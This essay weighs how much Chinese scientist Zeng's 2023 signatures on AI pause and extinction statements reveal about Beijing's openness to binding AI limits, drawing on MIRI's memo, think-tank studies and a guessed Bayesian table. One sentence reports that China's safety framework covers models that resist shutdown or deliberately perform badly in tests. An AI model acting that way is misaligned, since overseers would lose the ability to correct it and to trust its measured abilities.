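The first version of MIRI's memo, published in April 2026, begins with the claim that Beijing has been open to cooperating on AI governance since at least 2017. It lists eleven items as evidence of a desire to coordinate. Most are official, such as speeches by senior leaders and the Bletchley Declaration. Zeng's two signatures take up half a sentence near the end, just before his comparison of people with ants.

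MIRI doesn't claim that China would accept a pause or that Zeng speaks for the government. The official items are enough to support the claim that China is willing to engage, which is much weaker than claiming it is willing to stop. But MIRI campaigns for a halt, and a reader of a memo called "Promising Signals" may well take the signatures as a sign that China could join one. The signatures are far too weak as evidence to support that conclusion.

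The July version kept the opening claim and the sentence about the signatures word for word. MIRI added Xi's speech in Shanghai that month and the panel on which Zeng and Xue Lan appeared with Bernie Sanders. It removed a 2024 Economist article that had interpreted a party decision from July 2024 as a sign that Xi shared the "doomers' concerns". The decision had called for a system to supervise AI safety. Removing the article improved the memo. Singer, Elmgren and Guest point out in their 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, that the decision didn't specify which risks it meant, and that the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

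MIRI updated the memo again on 13 October and again made no changes regarding the signatures. It added a passage from China's latest AI safety framework, published in September, but not the foreign ministry's complaint about "fearmongering" from the same month. The memo lists promising signals and needn't include discouraging ones, but it is therefore not a balanced sample.

The items aren't independent either. Zeng appears in four of the thirteen in the October version, as a leader of an AI safety association, a speaker at the United Nations, a signatory and a panellist. Because all four reflect one man's opinion, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one would be. None of the three versions mentions Andrew Yao's signature on the superintelligence statement, which would have helped MIRI more. Singer and colleagues report that Xi once wrote publicly to Yao to praise his research.

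### Control and speed

Lee (2026) makes the opposing case in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition with China. Lee accepts that some people in China worry about the most advanced systems, and counts Chinese support for the extinction statement as part of the evidence. But Lee writes that this community "appears to wield far less institutional authority" than the bodies responsible for security and industry.

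According to Lee, Americans argue about safety and speed, while the Chinese government is torn between control and speed. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration want control over information, data and social order. The state planning commission and the industry ministry want factories, offices and households to adopt AI quickly. The government aims for the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A pause in training would do little to advance either goal. Chinese companies have more reason to fear a penalty for politically sensitive output than a future catastrophe.

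Lee gives no direct measure of the worried scientists' authority, such as a policy dispute they lost, but Lee's account fits what Chinese authorities have chosen to test. In July 2026 they were building a safety benchmark for large models, and Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, gives data leaks and invented answers as examples of the risks it addresses.

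However, Lee also notes that the two camps overlap, and that the Cyberspace Administration supervises the standards body behind the national AI safety framework. This supports MIRI's case more than Lee allows. In the framework's September edition, which MIRI quotes, the standards body raises the possibility that AI's development "may exceed human anticipation and control", and covers reports of models that resist shutdown or deliberately do badly in tests. People without authority can still have influence if a powerful regulator takes up their ideas. But nobody has shown that Zeng or his colleagues led the standards body to include these concerns, and the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier could have done so without them.

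Official Chinese statements about AI safety are also hard to interpret because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Western ideas of safe AI diverge from China's "in fundamental ways". An official who promises *anquan* may be thinking of censorship or hackers. The extinction statement is explicitly about extinction, so we know what its Chinese signatories were worried about.

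Zeng has moved closer to the official vocabulary. In November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, he told Guangming Online that strengthening safety isn't meant to limit development. He said research had shown that a model can be made highly safe with no real loss in problem-solving ability. He wanted the government to warn companies of hazards as a public service, and countries to notify each other of serious incidents. All of this is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible. If the best-known Chinese signatory of the pause letter now presents safety this way, his signature is a poor guide to what limits he would ask Beijing to accept, let alone what Beijing would agree to.

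### The association as a test

If the scientists who signed have influence, it should be visible in the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association is China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes and debuted at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents, describe it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government.

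Zeng is part of the association but has no known office in it. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found ten experts listed on the association's website without roles. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which has the same authors as the Carnegie study, named Zeng among the leaders featured on the website.

Zeng may have had a larger part in the idea. In September 2024, five months before the association's launch, he showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of the association's Chinese name. But several groups were then competing to become China's safety institute, and Tsinghua University came out ahead. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. DigiChina's list of the association's eight member institutions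 includes the Institute of Automation, but not the Beijing safety institute that Zeng runs.

It is unclear whether Zeng is still involved in the association. It held a closed workshop in Shanghai in July 2026, where Yao gave the opening remarks and Xue Lan was one of three main speakers. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) doesn't mention Zeng, though he could have been among the seventy or more people who attended. Renmin University, where he now works, isn't among the founding institutions it names. MIRI described him as part of the association's leadership in October, but its source was the Carnegie study, which was then sixteen months old.

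The association's limits matter more than its leadership. It doesn't test advanced models, although some of its members do, and it imposes no binding requirements on Chinese developers. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than a hundred full-time staff. The word order in the Chinese association's name also depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

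An official from the state planning commission has publicly confirmed that the government does support it. This shows that a ministry Lee places on the "speed" side can accept a body that talks about catastrophic risk. It may not show much more, because Singer and colleagues think the government supports the body mainly to take part in global discussions. The body has no power over Chinese companies, so the government gives up little by supporting it.

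There are some signs of influence on Chinese policy. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the association's leaders may be affecting how China's leadership sees AI. They also credit Chinese participation in the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit with making AI safety a legitimate policy priority, though one secondary to growth.

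That would make the signatures a small cause of Chinese policy as well as evidence about it. This is plausible, but the effect of a few professors' signatures can't be separated from the effect of the summit, where the government itself signed a declaration. There was no quick effect either. China finished its rules on generative AI less than two months after the extinction statement, and they were looser than the draft.

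In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments from an industry alliance that China's industry ministry guides. Far fewer Chinese companies have supported any Western statement, which suggests that they will sign when a Chinese body asks them to. The commitments were renewed under the association's name in July 2025, without DeepSeek. They closely follow an international set agreed in Seoul. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul version had fulfilled it by October 2025. Companies from other countries had a mixed record too.

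### Approved, tolerated or unnoticed

Suppose a reader starts with a 20 per cent chance that China's leaders would accept binding limits on the most advanced AI if the United States did too. Zeng's signature should raise that figure only to the extent that he was more likely to sign if they would accept such limits than if they wouldn't. The figure rises to 43 per cent if he was three times as likely to sign, and stays at 20 if he was equally likely either way. The ratios below are guesses, but they show how much the result depends on what officials knew.

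| What officials did | Guessed ratio | 20% becomes | Is it documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the signature beforehand | 3 | 43% | No, for either 2023 statement |
| Knew about it and tolerated it | 1.25 | 24% | Yes for the pause letter; for the extinction statement, only that they tolerated the opinion |
| Did not notice it | 1 | 20% | Very unlikely for the pause letter after 12 May 2023; possible for the extinction statement |

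No public document or interview shows that anyone at the Institute of Automation, the Academy or a ministry cleared either signature. No well-known rule required clearance, so it can't be assumed. Even approval would not necessarily mean that the government agreed with the statements, because a government may let a scientist sign to give the country a voice in a foreign debate.

There is much better evidence that the authorities tolerated Zeng's views. Wenhui Bao put his support for the pause in a headline, and Zeng remained a government adviser. His signature on the extinction statement got less attention, but Global Times published his Security Council briefing, in which he warned of extinction, the day after he gave it, so someone in authority must have known what he thought.

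Neither statement asked much of China, so even officials with no intention of limiting Chinese AI had little reason to object. They were therefore almost as likely to tolerate the signatures if Beijing would never accept limits as if it would, which is why the guessed likelihood ratio is close to one.

People below the leadership noticed the signatures, but that doesn't mean the leadership did, or that anyone still remembers them. In September 2026, the commentator He Yi called the idea of slowing AI an American plot in a piece from the state broadcaster's world-news service. His history of calls to slow AI begins with the pause letter and names Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio as signatories. He mentions no signatories from China, whose support would have complicated his claim.

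There is also a selection problem, because writers cite Zeng for signing and don't mention the scientists who didn't sign. If China had a thousand senior AI scientists and each had only a 0.3 per cent chance of signing, the chance of at least one signature would still be 95 per cent, regardless of the Politburo's view. A single Chinese signatory is therefore almost no evidence of the state's position, though a hundred from one institute would be much stronger evidence.

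A sceptic might doubt that the signatures show even what the scientists believe. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post, argues that Chinese scientists have learned which words Western colleagues like to hear, and that a statement from someone at Peking University doesn't mean the country's intellectuals take the matter seriously. This is a fair warning about someone known only for signing an English-language statement, but it doesn't fit Zeng, who has made the same argument in Chinese to party newspapers for more than three years.

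By late 2026 there was also more direct evidence of Beijing's position than a professor's signature. Lee reports that Xi and Donald Trump agreed in September to hold talks on superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but that neither agreed to slow anything down. After they met again in November, Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails". jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's own account of the meeting is short and adds little detail. For a reader who knows about these talks, Zeng's signatures on two statements in 2023 add little evidence about Beijing's position.

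For the Academy in particular, the best evidence is the association's founding document, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. It calls for early warnings about AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and for ways to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The Institute of Automation never signed the extinction statement, but it is a founding member of the association that presented this text in Paris, with the government's support.
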